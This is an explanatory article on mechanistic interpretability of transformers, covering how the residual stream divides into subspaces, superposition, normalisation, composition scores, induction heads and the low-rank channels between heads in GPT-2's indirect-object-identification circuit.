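# How a transformer's residual stream divides into subspaces, and what this means for reading features from a model

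## What the residual stream is and why it can hold separate subspaces

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each piece of text it processes. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the vector and adds its output back to it. The vector has several hundred entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, so it can hold many signals at once.

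How those signals share the stream matters to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a trained network produces its outputs. If a signal occupies its own part of the stream, a researcher can follow it from the component that wrote it to the components that use it, or remove it and see what changes. If signals overlap, measuring one also picks up some of the others. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study by the AI company Anthropic of very small transformers.

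### The stream as a sum

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width (768 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model). This vector is the stream's starting value at that token's position. The stream then passes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. The attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get the activations of several thousand neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each activation, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to width d. After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score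 for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the prediction of the next token.

Neither kind of layer overwrites the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll the updates into a single sum. Write h₀ for the embedding, and aₖ and mₖ for the outputs of the attention layer and the MLP layer in block k. The stream after block n is then

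hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ).

A middle layer therefore receives a single vector, the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote. The stream does no processing of its own, which is why Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel between layers.

Components read from and write to the residual stream linearly. A component reads by multiplying the stream by a matrix. It writes by multiplying its internal result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. An attention head has three matrices for reading and one, the output matrix, for writing. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head attends to, and the value matrix determines what information it takes from them. In GPT-2 small, each reading matrix reduces 768 numbers to 64 and the output matrix expands 64 back to 768, so each matrix reads from or writes to a subspace of at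 most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions.

### The linear algebra

Two directions are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle. Their dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, is then zero. For vectors of length 1, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions. Projecting a vector onto a direction means taking its dot product with a vector of length 1 in that direction. The result measures how much of the vector lies along that direction. Projecting onto a subspace does this for several orthogonal directions at once, keeping the part of the vector inside the subspace and dropping the rest.

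The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can have, which always equals the number of independent input directions it responds to. A head's output matrix in GPT-2 small has rank at most 64, so everything the head writes lies in the same 64-dimensional subspace, whatever the text.

Singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into simple parts. Each part takes the input's coordinate along one direction, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and outputs the result along one output direction. The input directions are orthogonal to one another, as are the output directions. For a model component's weight matrix, the large singular values mark the directions that the component mainly reads or writes. Principal component analysis finds orthogonal directions in a set of data vectors. The first principal component is the direction in which the vectors vary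 most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation orthogonal to those before it. If a few principal components account for nearly all the variation, the vectors vary mostly within a low-dimensional subspace.

### Two signals in four dimensions

Take a stream with four dimensions. One component writes a signal of strength 3 along u = (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2, where the division by √2 gives the direction length 1. Another component writes a signal of strength 2 along v = (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2. The stream holds

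3u + 2v = (5, 1, 0, 0)/√2 ≈ (3.54, 0.71, 0, 0).

The first two coordinates each mix both signals, and neither equals 3 or 2. Someone inspecting the coordinates one at a time would find two units that each respond to two unrelated things. Projection still separates the signals. The dot product with u is (5 + 1)/2 = 3, and the dot product with v is (5 − 1)/2 = 2. Both readings are exact because u and v are orthogonal.

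If a third component writes a signal of strength 2 along a direction w that has a cosine of 0.1 with u and is orthogonal to v, the reading along u rises from 3 to 3.2. The extra 0.2 is the new signal's strength times the cosine. The signal along u likewise adds 0.3 to the reading along w, making it 2.3 instead of 2. The reading along v stays at 2.

A reader can avoid this leak and recover 3 again by tilting its reading direction slightly away from w, rather than reading along the exact direction in which the writer wrote. This works as long as the writing directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Four dimensions have room for at most four such directions. With a fifth, no set of linear readers can separate all the signals for every combination of strengths.

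### Virtual weights and rotation

Suppose a component with internal activations a and output matrix W_out adds W_out·a to the stream. A later component multiplies the whole stream by its reading matrix W_in. The result is W_in·W_out·a plus a separate term for each other contribution to the stream. Elhage and colleagues call the product W_in·W_out a virtual weight. It connects the two components directly, even across dozens of layers, and researchers can compute it from the model's parameters without running the model.

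In the four-dimensional example, the virtual weights are single numbers. The virtual weight is 0 between a writer along u and a reader along v, 1 between a writer and a reader that both use u, and 0.1 between a writer along w and a reader along u. Between two heads in GPT-2 small, it is a 64-by-64 matrix. A virtual weight of zero rules out only direct influence, because a layer in between may read the signal from one subspace and write a transformed version into another. A large value shows that the model could use the connection, but not how much signal passes through it on ordinary text. The composition score, which reduces such a matrix product to one number between 0 and 1, has the same two limits.

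Virtual weights also explain why the architecture doesn't favor any particular coordinates in the stream. If we multiply the embedding and every output matrix by a rotation R, and have every reading matrix undo the rotation first, each product becomes W_in·R⁻¹·R·W_out, which equals W_in·W_out. The model's predictions therefore stay the same even though the numbers in the stream change. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such spaces as having no privileged basis. The neurons inside an MLP layer do have one, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result. The architecture gives no reason to expect meaning in a single coordinate of the stream rather than in a direction that combines several, although a few coordinates do prove special in trained models.

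### Messages, memory and deletion

Elhage and colleagues argued from this linear structure in 2021 that a transformer's layers could send different information to different later layers by placing it in different subspaces, since the stream has so many dimensions. This is easiest for attention heads. Each head works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to subspaces that don't overlap and never affect each other.

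Information also persists in the stream because nothing in the sum decays. A signal that block 2 writes is still present at block 40 unless another component writes its negative. On this view, the stream's dimensions work like memory or bandwidth. The embeddings leave much of the stream free. When Elhage and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the token embeddings and unembeddings of their wider models, a relatively small fraction of the dimensions accounted for most of the variance in each. They then pooled the two sets and found some dimensions that both used and others that only one used.

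The free space should still be in heavy demand. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there are about 100 neurons per stream dimension in the layers below and another 100 in the layers above, and the lower neurons can affect the upper ones only through the stream.

If space in the residual stream is short, clearing some of it would help. To delete the signal of strength 3 along u, a component would read 3 and write −3u, leaving everything orthogonal to u unchanged. Elhage and colleagues saw signs of this in the weights. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they subtract what they detect. Some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and write back roughly the negative of what they read there. Elhage and colleagues call these observations hints and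 add that such components may delete information only under certain conditions. I think that caution is right, because these weights show only that a component could clear space. Showing that later layers benefit requires intervening on the running model.

### How much random subspaces overlap, and how many fit

A simple calculation supports the claim that heads can easily use separate subspaces. If a vector of length 1 points in a random direction in d dimensions, each of d orthogonal directions holds 1/d of its squared length on average, so a fixed k-dimensional subspace holds k/d. The same applies to every vector of length 1 in a second, randomly placed k-dimensional subspace, so on average k/d of its squared length lies in the first subspace. This overlap is about 8% for 64-dimensional subspaces in a stream of 768 dimensions, and about 1% for GPT-3's 128-dimensional heads in a stream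 of 12,288.

For single directions, k is 1, so the average squared cosine is 1/d and a typical cosine is about 1/√d. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) gives the same scaling for the overlaps between a model's feature vectors. A typical cosine is 0.036 at a width of 768 and 0.01 at a width of 10,000, so two components with random directions would barely interfere with each other. Training can push an overlap well above this random level where one component depends on another's output, or below it where the two would interfere. A measured overlap means little without the random level as a baseline.

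A small average overlap is still not zero, and only a few subspaces can avoid overlap entirely. A stream of 768 dimensions holds at most 12 mutually orthogonal subspaces of 64 dimensions, since 12 × 64 = 768. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so the heads of a single layer could fill the stream. Tilting the reading directions does not raise the limit, because at most 12 subspaces of this size can be linearly independent. The model's 144 heads therefore cannot all have private, full-sized subspaces, though some could share one harmlessly, for instance if they are never active on the same text. The model also has 12 MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each, and every neuron writes along its own direction.

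### Superposition and its price

A network can store more features than it has dimensions if it gives up exact separation between them. A feature is some property of the text or of the computation, such as "this passage is in French". A space of d dimensions has only d mutually orthogonal directions, but it has room for far more that are nearly orthogonal. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* cites arrangements of roughly d²/2 vectors whose overlaps all stay near the square root of 1/d. For a width of 768, that comes to about 295,000 directions. Researchers call this way of storing features superposition, and they call the unwanted effect of one feature on the reading of another interference.

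Each leak is small, but they add up. If 50 other features of equal strength are active along random directions in a 768-dimensional stream, their leaks into one reading partly cancel and leave an error of around √(50/768), or a quarter of the signal's strength. With 5 active features, the error is about 8%. The error therefore depends more on how many features are active at the same time than on how many the model represents, and most properties of text are absent from most tokens.

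Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that training finds this solution in small networks. They trained networks to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them, and varied how often each feature was active. When the features were always active, the network kept the 5 most important ones in orthogonal directions and dropped the other 15. As the features became rarer, the network began to store extra ones, first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. This network passed its output through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. A purely linear version never stored extra features.

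Storing two features in opposite directions shows why the ReLU matters. Suppose a model stores feature A as a positive number on a line and feature B as a negative number on the same line. When only A is active, a ReLU of the number gives the correct value for A, and a ReLU of its negative gives 0 for B. The scheme fails only when both are active, which seldom happens if both are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that as two features in one dimension grow rarer, a ReLU reader recovers almost all of their variation, while every linear reader leaves at least half of the variation in each feature unexplained. It also reports that, in theoretical models, a single linear reader that handles every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once. Methods that search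 for the sparsest explanation of the vector need a width that grows only in proportion to that number, apart from a logarithmic factor.

Every component of a transformer first reads the residual stream through a linear map, so it always picks up some interference. An MLP layer can then filter out some of it because its neurons can suppress small inputs. An attention head's value and output matrices can't do this, so for a given attention pattern, the head copies the interference along with the signal.

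Researchers have not settled how far large language models rely on superposition, and Barez and colleagues class it as a hypothesis. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but this can have other causes. In the example of u and v, each coordinate responded to both signals even though the two directions were orthogonal and two dimensions were enough to hold them. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of the features. The directions must overlap, and a single reader of a stated type must still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Given the capacity arithmetic, some features in GPT-2 small almost certainly share the stream, but we would have to measure how many do and how much less accurately they can be recovered as a result.

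### Normalisation

Before a layer reads the stream, modern models rescale the vector to a standard length, which affects every subspace at once. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates first. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the subtraction and the learned constants are fixed linear operations, so researchers can merge them into the neighbouring matrices. They can't merge the division in the same way, because the length depends on everything in the stream.

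With 3 along u and 2 along v, the vector has length √13, or 3.61, and the reading along u after normalisation is 0.83. If the second component writes 6 instead of 2, the length grows to 6.71 and the reading along u drops to 0.45, although the value along u before normalisation is still 3. The effect is much weaker in a wide stream. If other signals add 1,000 to the squared length, the same change from 2 to 6 lowers the reading along u by less than 2%. Normalisation doesn't change the ratio between two readings at the same position, because it scales both by the same factor.

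*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) shows that removing this coupling entirely requires the subspaces to be orthogonal and the part of the vector inside each to always have the same length. A signal can then vary in direction within its subspace, but not in strength. A model may approach this arrangement in training, but is not forced to reach it. To test how much deviations matter, Menary, Kaski and Freitas trained models to add numbers, then changed the lengths of the vectors inside the attention layers by up to about 10%. Attention that had settled on one token moved to another 1% of the time. The disturbance was simulated and the models did only arithmetic, so this figure indicates only the rough size of the effect on one task. It suggests that the coupling is usually harmless but occasionally determines an output.

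Researchers usually hold the scaling factor fixed for a given input and treat the rest as linear. However, Elhage and colleagues note that signals passing through different layers get different factors, which makes their importance hard to compare. The vector also tends to grow as layers add to it, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that each layer's share shrinks as a result. An early signal keeps its original strength in the residual stream, but after normalisation a late layer receives less of it.

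### Streams that are no longer a plain sum

Some recent models change how the residual stream combines layer outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-AI models that carry several full-width streams in parallel. Before each layer, the model blends the streams into one input, and afterwards it spreads the layer's output back over all of them, using blending weights that depend on the text. Kimi's 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 model uses a different design called Attention Residuals. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that each layer in this design receives a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, and the model learns which of them to favour.

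According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. In both designs, however, the weights multiply whole vectors, so a signal keeps its direction between the layer that writes it and the layer that reads it. The virtual weight between two layers also still applies once it is multiplied by a number that varies with the input. But unlike in GPT-2, which uses a plain sum, outputs need not arrive with equal weight, and a signal can fade from view without being deleted, since a layer in K3 can give an earlier output little weight.

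### Three tools

Researchers intervene on a model to find out what it does, because weights and angles show only what it could do. In ablation, they remove part of the model's computation and measure how much worse the model performs. They can ablate a whole head by setting its output to zero or to its average, or a single direction u by subtracting the stream's projection onto u and leaving the rest unchanged.

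Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes, for example by tracking the difference between the scores of two candidate answers. The copied value can be a component's output, the whole stream at one position, or only the part of the stream inside a chosen subspace. If the output shifts toward that of the run the value came from, the value has some control over the behaviour.

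Both tools need a candidate to test, and a sparse autoencoder can propose candidates when nobody knows the features in advance. This small, separate network learns a dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as the stream has dimensions, and rewrites each vector as a sum of a few of them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. Barez and colleagues report that such dictionaries have recovered millions of features, many of them easier to interpret than single neurons, but warn that the method can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points did nearly as well on several standard tests as fully trained ones, so good scores don't prove that an autoencoder has found real features.

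## Induction heads: one head reading what an earlier head wrote

The first circuit that Elhage and colleagues explained as one component reading another's subspace is in a model much simpler than GPT-2, with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Some heads in the second layer continue repeated text. They need the output of a first-layer head to find the right token to copy. Elhage and colleagues named them induction heads and worked out from the weights how they operate.

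### The two parts of a head

Let xᵢ be the stream at the current position i, and xⱼ the stream at an earlier position j. A head multiplies xᵢ by its query matrix W_Q to get a short vector called the query, and multiplies xⱼ by its key matrix W_K to get another called the key. The dot product of the two is the attention score. Elhage and colleagues merge the two matrices into one:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K.

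A function called softmax turns the scores for all available positions into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to 1. The head then adds this vector to the stream at position i:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V.

W_V is the value matrix and W_O is the output matrix. The query-key matrix W_QK determines where the head attends, and the output-value matrix W_OV determines what it moves from there. If a researcher records the attention weights on a text and holds them fixed in a second run, an attention-only model's output is a linear function of its input tokens, ignoring normalisation.

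This separation limits what one head can do. Elhage and colleagues describe heads in a one-layer model that attend back to "keep" and raise the scores of likely continuations. A head that promotes "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also promote "bay" after "keep … in", because its output-value matrix receives only "keep", not the word at the current position.

One-layer models can copy too, and in one of them 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied tokens. But a first-layer key depends only on the token at its own position, so a head in a one-layer model can attend from "Harry" to "Potter" only if training has made "Potter" a plausible successor. It cannot look up what followed "Harry" earlier in the same text.

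### From "Harry Potter" to the next "Harry"

Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, with each name a single token. A first-layer head attends from every position to the one before it. At "Potter", this previous-token head reads the embedding of "Harry", multiplies it by its output-value matrix, and adds the result to the stream. The stream at "Potter" now holds the token's own identity and, in a different subspace, the fact that "Harry" came before it.

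The induction head in the second layer forms its keys from the second of these subspaces. Its key at "Potter" therefore encodes "Harry". At the later "Harry", the head forms its query from the current token's embedding. This query matches the key at "Potter", so the head attends there. Its output-value matrix reads the identity of "Potter" and writes it in a direction that the unembedding converts into a higher score for "Potter" as the next token.

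If e is the embedding of "Harry" and P is the previous-token head's output-value matrix, the part of the attention score that produces the match is

eᵀ W_QK P e.

This is large only if the induction head's keys read the subspace that P writes to and the combined matrix W_QK P gives high scores when the same token appears on both sides.

*What Survives the Reset* (2026) points out that this mechanism doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so the same weights handle any pair. If the current token has not appeared before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and contributes almost nothing. Matches don't have to be exact, because softmax gives some weight to partial ones. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can implement this soft matching. When the model's attention weights are very large, the circuit counts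 what followed exact matches. When they are moderate, it smooths the counts, much as older statistical language models did.

The previous-token head must write its signal to the stream before the induction head forms its keys. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) tested this with a synthetic task that requires finding a match and copying what follows it. Single-layer models failed, but in a two-layer model, previous-token heads emerged in the first layer and induction heads in the second, both just as the loss (the model's prediction error) dropped.

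### Three kinds of composition

A later head can use an earlier head's output in three ways. In key composition, the output affects the later head's keys, as in the induction circuit. In query composition, it affects the queries. In value composition, the later head reads the output through its value matrix and moves it to another position.

The first two come from expanding the attention score, as Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, does term by term. Split the stream at each position into the earlier head's output w and everything else, r. Then

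score(i, j) = rᵢᵀ W_QK rⱼ + rᵢᵀ W_QK wⱼ + wᵢᵀ W_QK rⱼ + wᵢᵀ W_QK wⱼ.

The first term doesn't involve the earlier head. The second is key composition and the third is query composition. In the last term, the earlier head contributes to both the query and the key. Wang proves that the normalised strength of this double connection can't exceed that of either one-sided connection, so it doesn't need a separate category.

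Value composition doesn't change the later head's attention pattern, so Elhage and colleagues treat the two heads as a single "virtual attention head". Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its output-value matrix is the product of their output-value matrices. Two previous-token heads combined this way would move information from two tokens back. Query and key composition can't be reduced to such a product, because they change where the later head attends.

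### The composition score

To measure these connections, Elhage and colleagues used the Frobenius norm, written ‖M‖, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For a reader matrix R and a writer matrix W, the composition score is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖).

W is the earlier head's output-value matrix. R comes from the later head and is W_QK for key composition, the transpose of W_QK for query composition, and the output-value matrix for value composition.

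The simplest case is a reader and a writer of rank one. Let R = a rᵀ, which reads only along r, and W = w bᵀ, which writes only along w. Their product is (r·w) a bᵀ, so

C = |r·w| ‖a‖ ‖b‖ / (‖a‖ ‖r‖ ‖w‖ ‖b‖) = |r·w| / (‖r‖ ‖w‖),

which is the absolute cosine of the angle between r and w. Take r = (1, 0, 0, 0) and w = (3, 4, 0, 0), and let a have length 2 and b length 7. Then ‖RW‖ is 3 × 2 × 7 = 42, ‖R‖ is 2 and ‖W‖ is 5 × 7 = 35, so C = 42/70 = 0.6. Doubling a or b would leave the score unchanged.

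For higher ranks, Wang shows that C² is a weighted average of the squared cosines between all of the reader's input directions and all of the writer's output directions. The weights come from the squared singular values, so the strongest directions count most. Scores for full-sized heads are easy to misread as a result. If one head wrote to 64 dimensions and another read exactly the same 64, both with equal strength in every dimension, the score would be only 1/8, because each writing direction would match one reading direction and be orthogonal to the other 63. A score of 1 requires both matrices to have rank one.

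### What the scores showed, and a correction

Elhage and colleagues computed all three scores for every pair of heads across the two layers and subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shapes. In their original diagram, only key composition was significant, and query and value composition appeared negligible. Several second-layer heads, the induction heads, read through their keys the output of a single first-layer head that attended mostly to the previous token. Most heads took no part in any composition.

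A software bug had distorted the diagram. The code reordered the matrices inside the product, which preserves eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. As a result, it accidentally measured how far an induction head's query used the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to. That quantity responds strongly to induction and filters out other composition. The corrected diagram still showed the key-side connection to the previous-token head, but this no longer appeared to be the model's only significant composition. Most notably, two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attended to the last several tokens.

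### Checking the account

Elhage and colleagues also tested the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help predict the next token. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

Elhage and colleagues also examined eigenvalues. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv. When an output-value matrix is extended to map input tokens to output scores, a positive eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own scores, which is roughly what copying means. In the key-composition term, positive eigenvalues similarly indicate that tokens match themselves. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but all the induction heads were strongly positive on both measures. These heads had been selected for their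 large composition scores, but that did not guarantee the result, because a large score does not determine the sign of the eigenvalues. The test is still imperfect, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can lower the scores of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

A separate ablation tested value composition. Elhage and colleagues recorded the attention patterns and kept them fixed in later runs. In the first of these runs, they saved every head's output but kept it out of the residual stream. In the next, they inserted the saved outputs in place of the new ones, which let heads contribute individually but not in chains. Comparing the losses showed that chains added little. Because the fixed patterns already contained the effects of query and key composition, this result shows only that value composition was unimportant.

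A more direct test of the circuit is to remove the previous-token heads and see whether induction stops. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) did this in three larger models. In Pythia 1B, removing eight such heads cut accuracy on synthetic induction from 4.05% to zero, while accuracy was 4.40% after removing matched random heads. This supports the circuit well, although accuracy was low to begin with. In OLMoE, removing previous-token heads cut accuracy from 4.80% to 0.30%, but the result is less specific because removing random heads also reduced accuracy to 1.30%.

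### What the small model leaves out

This analysis was possible because the toy model is simple. Elhage and colleagues note that MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the nonlinear functions in those layers prevent the simple expansion into matrix products used here. Models with more layers can also have longer chains of heads and more heads that do similar work.

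Another limit is that the toy models added positional information only when computing queries and keys, so it never entered the residual stream. GPT-2 adds it to the stream, which makes a different induction circuit possible. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) report evidence of this circuit in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An earlier head attends from the second "Harry" to the first and copies the first one's position to the second. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one in its query and attends to "Potter". This circuit uses query composition instead of key composition.

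Some models need both query and key composition. Masked diffusion language models fill in hidden tokens using text on either side, so a hidden position has no visible token from which to form a query. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) finds that a first-layer head supplies information about the neighbouring token to both the query at the hidden position and the key at the answer. The rarity of query composition in the toy model therefore doesn't extend to all transformers.

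### The 2022 follow-up

Olsson and colleagues extended the work to 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Because they could not analyse the weights of models with MLP layers in the same way, they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's score.

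"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examines whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage jumped early in training from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of loss. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period. Predictions also changed as induction heads would suggest. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

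To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could blend the current token's key with the previous token's. This gave a single layer the information about the previous token that a previous-token head normally supplies. One-layer models then showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. For the largest models, however, they had no ablations and called their evidence correlational. They also noted that the jump might mark when models learn to compose heads in general, with induction as only one result.

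Later work revised the broader claim. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They found that accuracy on tasks after ten examples in the prompt depended mainly on function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task itself. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads but keeping the top function vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. On the 2022 measure, induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to name two different abilities. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads start as induction heads during training.

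Later work has supported the circuit itself better, while also adding to it. Wang found that in GPT-2 small, one previous-token head writes most strongly to the key side of all five induction heads, even though GPT-2 also has the positional route. But Barez and colleagues describe the mechanism as more complex in deeper models with MLP layers.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, examined induction in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used sparse autoencoders to split the residual streams at the query and key positions into features, then calculated how much each pair of features added to the attention score. After a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". An earlier group of heads had marked the first "Sally" as following "Aunt", but the later heads also responded to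 names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", the "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after Mary" feature in the key, as in the toy circuit. Features for the name of an aunt or uncle also matched each other. Features from one pair barely interacted with features from the other, so the attention score combined at least two independent matches.

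## Low-rank channels between heads in GPT-2

In the two-layer toy model, composition scores for whole heads showed which heads worked together. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads with MLP layers in between, these scores are too noisy to pick out heads already known to interact. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, got a clear signal by splitting each head into 64 simple parts and scoring the parts separately. They found that some heads pass information to later heads through only one or two dimensions of the residual stream. The small capacity of these channels helps explain why GPT-2 loses track of items in a list.

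### The IOI task and its circuit

The starting point was a circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had mapped in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After Mary and John reached the park, John handed a ball to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). The model scored the correct name above the other in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The task can be solved by finding the names, dropping the one that appears twice, and outputting the other.

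Three groups of heads perform most of this computation. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat and where it appeared earlier. Inhibition heads act at the last token, "to". They attend to the second "John", read this signal through value composition, and write to the stream at "to". Mover heads use what the inhibition heads wrote through query composition. They form their queries from the stream at "to", attend mainly to "Mary", and copy that name to the output.

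Researchers name heads by layer and number, both counted from zero. Head 3.0 is a duplicate-token head, heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 are the inhibition heads, and head 9.9 is a mover head. Wang and colleagues identified the inhibition heads with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen paths. They replaced each head's contribution to the mover heads' queries with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. Doing this to the four inhibition heads shifted the mover heads' attention back towards the first "John".

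The full circuit has 26 heads and reproduces 87% of the model's average score difference between the two names. It is also quite redundant. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads give the inhibition heads much the same information. When Wang and colleagues removed all the mover heads at once, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Removing one connection from this circuit may therefore have little effect even if the model normally relies on it.

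### Splitting a head into 64 parts

Merullo and colleagues first computed composition scores for whole heads. Pairs that interact in the IOI circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They then applied singular value decomposition to each head's output-value matrix W, which in GPT-2 small has rank 64:

W = s₀u₀v₀ᵀ + s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + s₆₃u₆₃v₆₃ᵀ.

Each term is a rank-one matrix that reads along vₖ and writes along uₖ, scaled by the singular value sₖ. Its output stays on a single line in the residual stream, whatever the text is.

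The algebra shows how a whole-head score can hide a strong part. Let R be the later head's reading matrix, and let Cₖ be the composition score between R and part k alone. The directions vₖ are orthogonal, so the squared norms of the separate products add up, and the score C for the whole head satisfies

C² = p₀C₀² + p₁C₁² + … + p₆₃C₆₃²,

where pₖ is part k's share of the sum of the squared singular values. Suppose all 64 singular values are equal, one part has a score of 0.4 and the other 63 have scores of 0.1. The whole head then scores 0.11, barely above the 0.10 of a head with no special connection at all. A part with a small singular value is even easier to miss, since it gets less weight in the average.

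Scoring the parts separately made the connections between heads much clearer. Part 8.6.2 (the last number ranks parts by singular value, with 0 the largest) had a composition score with mover head 9.9 that was five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's parts. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant part. Duplicate-token head 3.0 connected to the inhibition heads through two parts, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2. These parts form the inhibition channel, a line for each inhibition head, and the duplicate-token channel, a plane for head 3.0.

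Merullo and colleagues also used the scores to recover much of the circuit without running the model. They started from part 7.9.6 of an inhibition head and looked for the earlier and later heads most strongly connected to it. Heads from the IOI circuit stood out much more clearly than they had with whole matrices, although the researchers judged this by eye and already knew which heads were in the circuit.

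A high score doesn't show what a connection is for. Part 8.3.0 had the strongest connection to head 9.9, but it belongs to no known group in the IOI circuit, and removing it lowered the inhibition measure described below by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. After "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gave "book" about 35% of its attention, compared with about 5% when the verb did not suit the noun. Adding the output direction of 8.3.0 to the stream raised head 9.9's attention to the token that head 8.3 had attended to, but only from 9% to 12% on average, and not in every example.

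### Removing the signal and setting it by hand

To test the inhibition channel, Merullo and colleagues defined an inhibition score as mover head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. A score of 1 means all its attention goes to the correct name, and 0 means the two get equal attention. They then set one singular value in one inhibition head to zero, which deletes the corresponding component and leaves the other 63 unchanged. Deleting the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, except in head 7.3, where the deletion had little effect on its own.

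These drops are modest, but three other inhibition heads were still working each time. A stricter experiment kept only one part of each inhibition head. Keeping the parts that composed most strongly with the mover head preserved an inhibition score of 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the intact model. Keeping the parts with the largest singular values preserved only 0.04. A direction's usefulness for this task therefore depended on whether the next head read it, and the direction in which a head writes most strongly was nearly useless. The drop from 0.7 to 0.3 also means that the four lines carry only part of the effect.

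A part such as 8.10.1 can write only along one line, so its signal is a single number, positive or negative. To set this number directly, Merullo and colleagues next replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a chosen multiple of a direction along that line. They used 200 IOI sentences, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first. Large negative multiples made the mover head avoid whichever name came first, and large positive multiples made it avoid whichever came second. Parts with other functions and randomly chosen heads did not have this effect.

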